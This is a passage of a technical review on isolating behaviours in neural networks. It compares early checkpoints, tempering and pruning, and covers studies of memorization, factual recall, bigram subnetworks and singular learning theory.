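The counts at low sparsity probably have little to do with pruning. Just rounding the weights to 16 bits gave 2,019 such images, although it left accuracy at 76.7%. Two groups of 30 networks seem to differ on about that many images by chance.

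The affected images were harder than average even for unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly. In one study, 85 participants judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. The affected images were also more likely to show several objects (59% against 40%) or to require a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab (44% against 9%). Pruning therefore doesn't separate mislabeled images from correctly labeled but difficult ones, and neither do early checkpoints or tempering.

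*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on text, using BERT and an older type of network. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the gentlest of eight pruning methods changed BERT's majority answer on 3% of examples at 20% sparsity and on 13% at 90%. The affected texts tended to be longer and contain more difficult words. They came from both rare and common classes, except for the most common ones, so class rarity doesn't explain the effect.

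Both studies trained the networks during or after pruning, so they show what a network with fewer weights fails to learn or keep. A finished network may lose something different when a researcher removes weights without training it further.

### Facts and in-context learning

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) pruned finished models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, mainly using SparseGPT, to test how many weights could be removed before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

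| Task | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, from memory | 30% |
| Questions from a knowledge database, from memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions, with a passage that contains the answer | 50% |
| Google search questions, with a passage that contains the answer | 60% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that contradicts the known answer | 70% |

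Models that had fewer parameters from the start showed the same pattern. Compared with larger models, they lost much more factual recall than in-context learning.

This is promising for the copying example. Early checkpoints could separate copying from recall only for passages the model memorizes late, but pruning might weaken recall in the finished model and leave copying intact. The thresholds only show where performance on a task begins to drop, so a researcher would still have to measure how much recall remains at, say, 60% sparsity.

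In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) warn that earlier comparisons of this kind often confused the ability with the answer format. The fragile task usually required the model to write an exact answer, while the robust one was multiple choice. This is less of a problem for the trivia questions above, because the model had to write the answer whether or not it was given a passage.

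Their own experiments damaged eight models in seven ways, including random noise, removal of random weights, Wanda and SparseGPT. They fitted the remaining ability on each task, corrected for guessing, with

$$c = e^{-n\,h(d)},$$

where $h(d)$ is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and $n$ is the task's fragility. For short answers, the type of damage barely affected which tasks failed first. Within a model, the order under pruning and another form of compression had a median correlation of 0.875 with the order under random damage. Tasks failed earlier if the intact model preferred the right answer by a smaller margin. Format mattered too, since writing an answer was 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it from a list, and writing it twice in a fixed template was 8 times as fragile.

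Pruning damaged some kinds of factual recall sooner than others. Recall of well-known countries' capitals was among the last abilities to fail, while the ability to answer questions from a broad knowledge exam failed earlier than the average task. Within a task, facts with rare answers tended to be lost first.

The formula also shows how different two behaviors must be for pruning to separate them. To keep 80% of the target and only 5% of the confounder, the confounder must be

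$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.8} \approx 13$$

times as fragile as the target. If the order is really the same for all these kinds of damage, a researcher who can't separate two short-answer abilities with one pruning rule is unlikely to succeed by switching to another. On long tasks such as coding and multi-step reasoning, though, the order was less stable.

A related approach removes attention heads that a model doesn't need for ordinary text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) used general language tests to find redundant heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia models. Without these heads, the models reproduced substantially fewer memorized passages and largely kept their language ability. Removing random heads also reduced recitation, but it raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 10 to 147. The search for redundant heads didn't use memorization scores, so the loss of memorized text is informative.

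### Rare features that seem to survive

One result appears to contradict the finding that pruning removes rare knowledge first. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on models before and after pruning and matched their features. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. They suggest that frequent features are easier to damage because they share weights with many others.

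The matching method may have produced much of this difference. Two autoencoders trained on the same unpruned model with different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features, but 50% to 80% of features matched between the unpruned and pruned models at low sparsity. If the autoencoders in the second comparison started from the same random weights, many features could match for that reason alone, and rarely active features would match best because training changes them least.

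A feature's survival also didn't predict its importance. Switching off well-matched features changed the model's predictions about as much as switching off poorly matched ones. A feature can change direction and still serve the same function, so these results are weak evidence about which behaviors pruning removes.

### Bigram subnetworks

Subnetwork searches can find very small parts of a model that perform a task. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for weights that predict the next token from the current one alone, as language models briefly do early in training. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found a subnetwork with 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those available to the search. Its loss on each token had a correlation of 0.96 with that of a table of two-word statistics, compared with 0.63 for the full model.

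The search also worked on checkpoints, where it could find this behavior long after the full model had started making better predictions. The behavior was easiest to extract at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions had come closest to two-word statistics. With 500,000 weights, the correlation was about 0.95 at that step and 0.92 by the end of training. Throughout training, most of the weights it kept were in feed-forward layers, especially the first.

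Removing the subnetwork from the full model damaged it so severely that it repeated a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. The trained model therefore relies on the subnetwork's weights, but this doesn't show that it uses them to make two-word predictions. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the full model makes such predictions internally.

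### The heuristic core

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) used a search to study how a model learns a general skill. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on most examples by checking whether the sentences share many words, but this shortcut fails on a pair such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". BERT learned to handle the ordinary examples early in this training and some of the difficult ones much later.

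The search removed attention heads while keeping the outputs on the training task close to the full model's. With half of the components removed, twelve searches from different seeds gave subnetworks whose accuracy on ordinary examples was within 3 percentage points of the full model's, but whose accuracy on one kind of difficult example ranged from 4% to 50%. With 70% removed, the subnetworks still got about 75% of ordinary examples right but almost none of the difficult ones.

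Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork at both levels of sparsity. Four of them attended to words that occur in both sentences, as the shortcut requires. All nine appeared in subnetworks from a checkpoint just before the model began to generalize. As the model generalized, the smallest subnetwork that could match its performance on difficult examples grew, whereas in grokking the general solution needs fewer components than memorization.

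Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model builds the general skill on top of the shortcut. Switching off the nine heads supports this, because it sharply reduced accuracy on the difficult examples instead of removing the shortcut's influence. Heavy pruning, like an early checkpoint, can therefore isolate the shortcut, but neither method can isolate a general skill that depends on the shortcut's components.

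### Masks that create a behavior

A mask can give a network a behavior it didn't have before. For example, a network that computes $3x - 3x$ always outputs zero. Removing one of the two weights, without changing the other, makes it output $3x$ or $-3x$.

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues showed that pruning alone can make a network with random weights accurate. They gave each weight in a large image classifier a score, then used gradient descent to adjust the scores while leaving the random weights fixed. The network used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. The resulting subnetwork was as accurate on ImageNet as ResNet-34, a smaller standard network trained in the usual way.

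They explain why such subnetworks should exist with a simple calculation. Suppose a random subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of being close enough to a good trained network. If the subnetworks were independent, the probability that none of $S$ subnetworks is good enough would be

$$(1-q)^S.$$

A network with $n$ weights has $2^n$ subnetworks, so this probability can become extremely small as the network grows.

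The same method works for language. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built a translation model by applying different masks to a single random layer. With token vectors from a trained model, it scored 98% as high as a small trained transformer on one translation test and 92% as high as a larger one on another.

A mask over single weights can also hold a great deal of information. Specifying which 1.4 million of Pythia's 805 million available weights belong to the bigram subnetwork takes

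$$\log_2 \binom{805 \text{ million}}{1.4 \text{ million}} \approx 15 \text{ million bits},$$

or nearly 2 megabytes. Choosing half of BERT's 144 attention heads takes only about 140 bits, which leaves much less room to write a new behavior into the mask. Bhaskar and colleagues masked whole heads and layers partly for this reason.

Chang and Bergen checked for the problem by running their search on untrained models. With no pressure to keep the subnetwork small, its correlation with bigram statistics was 0.90 in an untrained one-billion-parameter Pythia and 0.99 in the trained one. The correlation also reached 0.99 when they gave the untrained model the trained model's token vectors and readout. A high correlation is therefore almost no evidence that training built a bigram mechanism into the layers between the token vectors and the readout. The damage from removing the subnetwork is better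 evidence that its weights matter.

Repeating the search with new seeds isn't a sufficient check either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that ordinary searches return overlapping subnetworks, which makes it look as if the model has one mechanism for the behavior. A search that steers away from earlier results can find different subnetworks that produce the same behavior. A close match to the full model's outputs also doesn't settle which subnetwork is best. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared subnetworks of the same size from the same search method and found that the one with the closer match could do worse on new prompts.

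General pruning rules can also remove weights that cancel each other out, and so create behaviors by accident. But they are much less likely to create the behavior the researcher is studying.

### Testing a subnetwork on a later task

One way to guard against an invented behavior is to find the subnetwork using one task and test it on another. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on an artificial language of brackets. Every bracket had to close, but pairs could cross, as in "( [ ) ]". They searched for the half of the attention heads that best preserved performance on this language, then trained the full model on ordinary English for 10,000 steps.

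They applied the mask only after that. The chosen heads predicted English better than random sets of the same size and better than the other half of the heads. They also did better on a grammar test. The search had finished before the English training began, so it couldn't have fitted the mask to English.

The full model was still better, so the other heads also contributed. Accuracy fell more on word forms than on sentence structure, which fits the idea that brackets mainly teach a model about structure. The experiment shows that the model still depends on the chosen heads, but they may simply be useful for almost any text, or they may have taken on new functions during the English training.

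### Retraining and the length of training

Developers often retrain a pruned network to recover some of its accuracy. This is a bad idea when the goal is to isolate a behavior, because retraining can bring back the confounder or teach the network a new way to produce the target.

Retraining a pruned network can also have more than one outcome. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Three-regime Model of Network Pruning*, pruned small image classifiers and retrained two copies of each pruned network with different random batches. When the original network had trained for a long time and pruning left few weights, averaging the two copies' weights produced a network with much higher training error than either copy. The copies had settled into separate solutions, so a mechanism in one might not exist in the other.

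The length of the original training also affected accuracy. Networks originally trained for fewer epochs were more accurate after retraining when pruning removed most of their weights, but less accurate when most of the weights remained. Batch size had similar effects.

The same sparsity can therefore weaken two checkpoints to different degrees. A researcher who prunes several checkpoints should compare them both at the same sparsity and at a similar rise in loss on unrelated text. *On the Relationship Between Model Training Dynamics and Early Pruning Periods* reports that some small image classifiers could be pruned well before the end of training, losing up to 90% of their weights without a significant drop in accuracy.

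### Removing low-curvature directions

Researchers can also remove directions in weight space instead of single weights. To reduce memorization, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) removed directions in which the loss, averaged over many texts, has little curvature.

A small change to the weights can easily ruin a memorized passage, so the loss on that passage has high curvature. The average curvature over many passages can still be low, because each memorized passage depends on different directions. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 500 for one passage in a sample of 100,000 and zero for the others. Its average curvature is 0.005. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1, so it looks far more important.

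For each weight matrix $W$, the method finds directions of the layer's input, with strengths $\mu_j$, and directions of the gradient at its output, with strengths $\lambda_i$. It then rewrites the matrix in terms of these directions:

$$C = U_G^\top\, W\, U_A, \qquad \text{curvature of entry } C_{ij} \approx \lambda_i\,\mu_j.$$

Next, the method keeps just enough of the highest-curvature entries to account for a chosen share of the total curvature, sets the rest to zero and converts the matrix back. For OLMo 2 7B, Merullo and colleagues kept 60% of the curvature in parts of three feed-forward layers. They compared this with removing the weakest directions of the weight matrices, and with searching for weights whose removal makes the model forget a given set of passages.

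| Method | Training passages still recited | Historical quotes still recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Remove low-curvature directions | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Remove weakest directions of the weights | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Search for weights to forget given passages | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The search did well on passages like those it had trained on but much worse on the quotes, which suggests that it had partly overfitted the mask to its training passages. The two general methods did about equally well in this model. In a version with one billion parameters, the curvature method reduced recitation of the quotes to 28%, compared with 40% for the simpler method.

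One test had a known confounder, because 10% of the image classifier's training labels were random. The network originally gave 82% of these mislabeled images their random label and 10.5% their true label. Removing low-curvature directions changed these shares to 3.5% and 66.5%, and raised accuracy on new images from 67% to 72%. The network had apparently kept a general way of recognizing the images, which memorization had overridden.

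In the language model, the method also harmed abilities that are not simply recitation. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

| Type of task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Questions with the answer in the prompt | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

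In one word problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original but wrongly added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities.

Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether arithmetic got worse because the model had memorized sums or because exact calculation relies on directions that the model uses for few texts. The method is therefore reasonable for studying logic or copying with less interference from recall, but poorly suited to separating arithmetic from memorization.

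The edit is also not entirely neutral, because Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by testing the effect on memorized passages. They don't claim to have erased the memories, which might return after further training. Even when the edited model no longer recites a passage, it may retain parts of the recall mechanism, which a researcher tracing circuits could mistake for parts of the target.

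## Checkpoints, tempering and pruning compared

Researchers can weaken a model by going back to an earlier checkpoint, by tempering the trained weights or by pruning them. The choice matters only if these methods remove behaviors in different orders, and in the simplest networks they remove them in the same order.

### One linear network weakened in three ways

Consider again the linear network that learns a strong mode of size 4 and a weak mode of size 1. If it has learned them to strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, its loss is

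$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - a_1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a_2)^2.$$

Deleting the strong mode from the trained network raises the loss by 8, and deleting the weak one raises it by 0.5.

An early checkpoint can have the strong mode but little of the weak one. With the starting weights from the earlier example, gradient descent has by time 1.2 learned 97% of the strong mode and 10% of the weak one.

Tempering also leaves the strong mode mostly intact. In a simplified calculation where the sampler changes each strength directly and there is no prior, the probability of a sample is proportional to $e^{-L/t}$, so each strength varies around its trained value with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t}$. At a temperature of 1, the strong mode has a strength of 4 ± 1 and the weak mode 1 ± 1. The weak mode drops below half its trained strength in 31% of samples, compared with 2% for the strong mode.

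Pruning acts on the network's singular values, which measure how much the network amplifies each of its independent directions. Here they are 4 and 1. Setting the smaller one to zero removes the weak mode and leaves the strong one intact.

The methods agree because the size of a mode determines how fast gradient descent learns it, how much learning it reduces the loss, and how large its singular value is. In other networks, these three properties can rank the modes differently. Even in this network, changing the optimizer can make the methods disagree. With simplified Muon, no checkpoint has most of the strong mode and little of the weak one, but the trained network is the same as with gradient descent, so tempering and pruning would still remove the weak mode first.

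### Four kinds of behavior

The table compares the methods on behaviors that differ in how common they are and how long they take to learn. "Shown" means experiments support the entry in at least one kind of network, and "predicted" means the entry follows from theory but has not been tested directly.

| Behavior | Early checkpoint | Tempered final model | Pruned final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and simple, such as copying a repeated phrase | Present (shown) | Present (predicted) | Present (shown) |
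| Rare and simple, such as an uncommon fact | Mostly absent (shown) | Absent (predicted) | Mostly absent (shown) |
| Common but slow to learn, such as a sparse parity | Absent (shown) | Present (predicted) | Unknown |
| Present only early in training, such as in-context learning that later fades | Present (shown) | Unknown | Unknown |

The second row has exceptions. Pythia begins to memorize some passages within its first 1,000 steps, although each makes up a tiny part of its training data. Some indirect evidence supports the prediction for tempering, because noise damaged a small network's memory of mislabeled digits first.

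The prediction in the third row assumes that tempering depends on how precisely the weights must be set, not on how long gradient descent took to find them. Learning a parity that appears in many examples lowers the loss a lot, so the parity should survive tempering. It might survive pruning too, since a parity of three bits needs only the weights connected to those bits, but nobody seems to have tested this with a general pruning rule.

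The last row is the hardest to fill in. Chang and Bergen could still extract two-word prediction from fully trained models by searching for it, but such a search can build a behavior that the model doesn't use. In the small transformers that lost in-context learning, the second layer still worked for both the old strategy and the new one. Damaging the rest of the network might bring copying back, or it might destroy both strategies.

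If the confounder is rare and the target common, a researcher can start with pruning. Pruning works on the final model, so the researcher doesn't have to show that an early mechanism survived. If the confounder is common but slow to learn, an early checkpoint is the only method with experimental support. An early checkpoint is useless if the target is slow to learn.

### Training stages and posterior transitions

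The third row depends on whether training goes through the same stages as the Bayesian posterior. Because tempering depends only on the product $n\beta$, halving the number of examples $n$ has roughly the same effect as doubling the temperature. If a network acquired behaviors in the same order as the posterior does with increasing data, an early checkpoint and a strongly tempered model would contain about the same behaviors.

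Singular learning theory describes the posterior's side of this comparison. Take a region of weight space whose best point has loss $L$ and learning coefficient $\lambda$. Its free energy is approximately

$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

and the region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior's probability. With little data, a simple but inaccurate solution can win. A more complex and accurate one overtakes it at the sample size $n^*$ where

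$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{complex}} - \lambda_{\text{simple}}}{L_{\text{simple}} - L_{\text{complex}}}.$$

For instance, if the coefficients differ by 5 and the losses by 0.01, the switch comes at about 4,200 examples.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, proposed that whenever a network moves from one kind of solution to another during training, the posterior has a transition between the same two kinds at some sample size. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

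They tested it on a tiny network that compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs them. Only one of the six is nonzero at a time. The network represents each number by an arrow in the plane, and in its solutions the arrows form regular polygons. A pentagon represents five of the numbers and ignores the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six. The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon (0.048 versus 0.069) but a higher coefficient (8.5 versus 7). They predicted from theory that the posterior would switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples, and when they sampled from it, the switch occurred between 600 and 700.

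Training runs that started near a square stayed for long periods at losses that matched these polygons, and some moved on from squares to pentagons. As the loss fell, the estimated coefficient rose. In the analysis, all but two of the transitions appeared to have counterparts in the posterior, and the results for those two were inconclusive. Chen and colleagues never saw a run go from a pentagon to a hexagon, although this transition does occur in the posterior. They suggest that it may be very unlikely at any given training step.

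This is consistent with the hypothesis, which claims only that training transitions have posterior counterparts, not the reverse. But it means that tempering and checkpoints aren't always interchangeable, because a model can have a simpler neighbor in the posterior that no training run passes through on the way to that model.

The hypothesis also doesn't predict when a transition happens. Suppose a label is the parity of 3 out of 50 bits. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices of bits, so checking all 19,600 choices against 20 examples would nearly always identify the right one. Gradient descent needs far more examples. A posterior over a network's weights would also need more than 20, because it includes many other functions, but the calculation shows how far training can lag behind what the data already determine.

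### Stages in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible expected reward and the agent's own. In the experiment, an agent controlled a mouse that had to reach a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner, but otherwise it could be anywhere.

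In a typical training run, the mouse first moved up or left at random. It then headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change, while the estimated learning coefficient rose. Across 25 runs, the coefficient averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

When later rewards counted for almost as much as immediate ones, agents could go straight from the first stage to the third. With one combination of settings, only some runs skipped the middle stage, so a researcher looking for the corner-seeking agent would find it in the checkpoints of some runs but not others.

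Elliott and colleagues argue that later training can replace an early policy instead of refining it. One example is the corner-seeking mouse, which belongs in the last row of the table above. Nobody has tested whether tempering or pruning the final agent would bring back the corner-seeking behavior. The estimated coefficient also fell slowly during the last stage while the mouse's behavior stayed the same, so the weights kept changing after the policy had settled.

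These results match the pattern the theory predicts, but only in one small environment. Elliott and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the posterior and gradient-based training as an open problem.

### Gradient descent as a tempered posterior

A more direct link would be a proof that gradient descent itself samples from something like the posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, derive such a link for the late part of training with plain stochastic gradient descent. They model the weights as particles spreading through a porous material. If the process settles down, the probability of finding the weights at $w$ is locally

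$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma L(w)}{D}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the gradient's pull and $D$ is how fast the weights spread. The ratio $D/\gamma$ acts as a temperature. Because $D$ depends on the local learning coefficient, different regions have different temperatures, and training ends up more often in regions that it can easily reach.

To test this, they trained many small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the clusters with samples from SGLD. One cluster was more common among the gradient descent solutions than in the posterior. After they corrected for accessibility, the two distributions nearly matched. But the correction has an adjustable scale, which they chose by checking how well the theory fit the gradient descent solutions, so the close match is weaker evidence for the theory than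 it seems.

We can infer little about early checkpoints from this result, because it assumes that training has reached an approximately steady state, which a model 2% of the way through training has not. It also doesn't fully cover optimizers such as Adam. *You Are What You Eat (2025)*, a paper on how training data shapes models, cautions more generally that the weights found by gradient descent aren't necessarily the most probable ones under the posterior.

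The comparison with tempering is more useful for raw checkpoints, which are saved before the learning rate is lowered. In the river valley picture, noise between batches adds about $\eta\sigma^2/4$ to the loss for each steep direction, and tempering adds about $t/2$. A raw checkpoint therefore resembles a model tempered at $t = \eta\sigma^2/2$, and annealing lowers that temperature. An early raw checkpoint has learned less than the final model and also has noisier weights.

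### How to compare the methods fairly

Researchers have to compare the methods by experiment because theory doesn't establish what each one removes. A fair comparison needs the same rise in loss for every method, the same measure of the target, several runs or samples, and a control that adds random noise.

The linear network shows why these matter. Each method in the table below raises the loss by 0.5, or by an average of 0.5 if the method is random. The last method adds equally strong noise to all the weights, without favoring low-loss settings. Percentages are relative to each mode's trained strength.

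| Method | Strong mode | Weak mode |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at time 1.03 | 90% | 7% |
| Pruning the smaller singular value | 100% | 0% |
| Tempering at a temperature of 0.5 | 100% ± 18% | 100% ± 71% |
| Plain noise | 100% ± 22% | 100% ± 45% |

Tempering makes the weak mode unreliable without lowering its average strength. Averaging over many samples would hide this effect, so the comparison has to include the scores of individual samples. In relative terms, tempering disturbs the weak mode four times as much as the strong one, while plain noise disturbs it twice as much as the strong one. Because plain noise also affects the weak mode more, the strong mode's survival is not by itself evidence that tempering protects useful computations, but the larger contrast under tempering is.

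Matching the methods on something other than loss can be badly misleading. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removing 729 redundant attention heads from GPT-2 XL reduced the number of memorized passages it recited when given 32-token prompts from 5,540 to 473. Removing 729 random heads reduced the number to 330, which makes random removal look better at erasing memories, but it also wrecked the model.

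Two damaged models with equal loss can still have different abilities. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove (2026)* compared rounding a model's internal activations with adding random noise to them. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods differed by only 0.1 in perplexity, but noise made the model fail more than twice as many of the questions it had previously answered correctly than rounding did. In another test, rounding to 3 bits lowered an induction score to 0.001, while noise of the same size left it at 0.68.

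Some methods do similar damage when they raise loss by the same amount. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization (2026)*, removing 17.5% of the weights of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model raised its perplexity by 13%, about as much as rounding to 6 bits did, and the two methods largely damaged the same features.

Total loss is a poor guide to which behaviors are gone, especially for tempering, so a researcher should also compare the methods at settings that preserve the same amount of the target behavior. If each method preserves 80% of the target, the best one is the one that preserves the least of the confounder.

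Repeating a checkpoint experiment means training with other seeds, and repeating a tempering experiment means sampling several models. Magnitude pruning has no randomness, but other pruning rules depend on a sample of text, which can be varied. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning (2023)* pruned LLaMA-7B with ten different samples. With one text per sample, SparseGPT gave an average perplexity of 55 with a spread of 11. With 128 texts, the average fell to 11 and the spread to 0.3. Wanda's average changed much less, from 12.5 to 11.6.

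### Comparisons on language models so far

No published study seems to have applied checkpoints, tempering and pruning to the same language model and measured which behaviors each removes. Several studies cover parts of this comparison. For example, Wang and Bagci compared pruning with random damage in finished models, and Ji and colleagues used sampling at several checkpoints of one Pythia model.

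Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, come closest to this comparison. They used a version of SGLD to estimate the local learning coefficient of checkpoints from Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also rounded each checkpoint's weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Additional experiments used pruning, random noise and another form of compression.

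They expected a connection because rounding moves the weights to the nearest point on a grid, and the grid must be fine enough that this point still has a low loss. If a model has $d$ weights and the acceptable rise in loss is $\varepsilon$, the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

The measurements supported a close connection between the estimated coefficient and the number of possible values the models needed per weight. Both rose during training. Over a large part of training, a straight line explained 98% of the variation in the number of values, although Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fit.

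This gives some support to SGLD as a measure of complexity, and it shows that the same amount of rounding harms a later checkpoint more. But the study measured only total loss, and two models with equal coefficients can tolerate the same rounding while losing completely different behaviors.

The ten Pythia runs with 410 million parameters would suit the missing experiment. A researcher could pick an early checkpoint from each run, then temper and prune that run's final model until its loss on unrelated text matches the checkpoint's. Measuring copying, recall of rare facts and irregular verbs in the resulting models would test most of the first two rows of the table of behaviors.

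### Checkpoints and smaller models

A smaller model from the same family is another kind of weakened model. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) compared smaller models and checkpoints as ways to predict which passages the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would memorize. A passage counted as memorized if the model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

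In the table, precision is the share of the weaker model's recited passages that the final 12-billion-parameter model also recites. Recall is the share of the final model's recited passages that the weaker model also recites. The compute column is calculated from the model sizes and the amount of training.

| Weaker model | Training compute, relative to the final model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
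| 1.4B, fully trained | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 12B, early checkpoint | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 2.8B, fully trained | 23% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 12B, later checkpoint | 30% | 91.5% | 57.5% |
| 6.9B, fully trained | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B, later checkpoint | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |

In these results, smaller models found more of the passages that the final model would memorize than checkpoints did at similar compute. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The corrected version concludes that checkpoints are "similarly ineffective" once compute is taken into account. Larger, briefly trained models tended to do better than smaller ones only when the budget was below about 1% of the compute used for the full training run.

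The comparison is rough because Biderman and colleagues tracked memorization within a run only for the first 23 million training sequences. Later work is slightly more encouraging. Eichin and colleagues could predict memorization from around step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training. Loss alone was a weaker predictor for the larger models, but gradient information partly compensated. Eichin and colleagues describe their method as a proof of concept, and a 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues still lists predicting memorization as an open problem.

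Precision matters more than recall for isolating a behavior. Only about 8% of the passages that the early checkpoint has memorized are ones that the final model hasn't. A researcher can also follow an attention head from an early checkpoint to the final model, whereas the heads of a smaller model have no fixed counterparts in a larger one.

### Combining methods

Vaintrob suggested combining methods that have opposite effects. An early checkpoint removes confounders that are harder to learn than the target. Tempering that checkpoint could then remove confounders that are easier to learn but reduce the loss only slightly relative to their complexity.

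Copying in Pythia is a natural candidate for combining an early checkpoint with tempering or pruning. At step 3,000, the model has induction heads but hasn't yet memorized the passages it learns late. No checkpoint can separate copying from memories of frequently repeated passages, which start to form earlier. But those memories barely reduce loss on ordinary text, so tempering or pruning the checkpoint might weaken them and leave copying mostly intact.

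The combination won't work for confounders that are learned early and are also very useful for prediction. Common behaviors tend to be both, so many confounders learned before the target will also persist longer than it does as the model is damaged. The early preference for frequent words is the worst case, because it contributes to the prediction of every token.

*Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models (2024)* provides some evidence for this concern. It trained language models on various tasks, then trained them to forget those tasks. The examples a model learned first were typically the last it forgot, although the correlation was modest. The models could already do some of the tasks beforehand, so the order may reflect what they knew at the start more than how hard each example was. If tempering and pruning follow a similar pattern, combining them with checkpoints will mainly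 help with exceptions such as frequently repeated passages.

Tempering could also teach the model the confounder that the researcher chose an early checkpoint to avoid, because SGLD's gradient steps would continue the model's training. Penalizing changes from the checkpoint's predictions would prevent this, but the samples might still be little more than random noise, as Ji and colleagues found.

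Pruning is therefore the more practical method to combine with checkpoints for now, since it can weaken a checkpoint without further training. The pruning would have to follow a general rule, because subnetwork searches, like those run on checkpoints by Chang and Bergen and by Bhaskar and colleagues, favor the task chosen for the search.

Each method also weakens the target. If an early checkpoint has 80% of the final model's copying ability and pruning preserves 80% of that, only 64% remains. Trying many combinations also raises the risk that one will appear to work by chance. Five checkpoints and five levels of sparsity give 25 models. If each had an independent 5% chance of a misleading success, the chance of at least one would be 72%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint and the sparsity before they run the intervention, based only on how strong the target and the confounder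 are.
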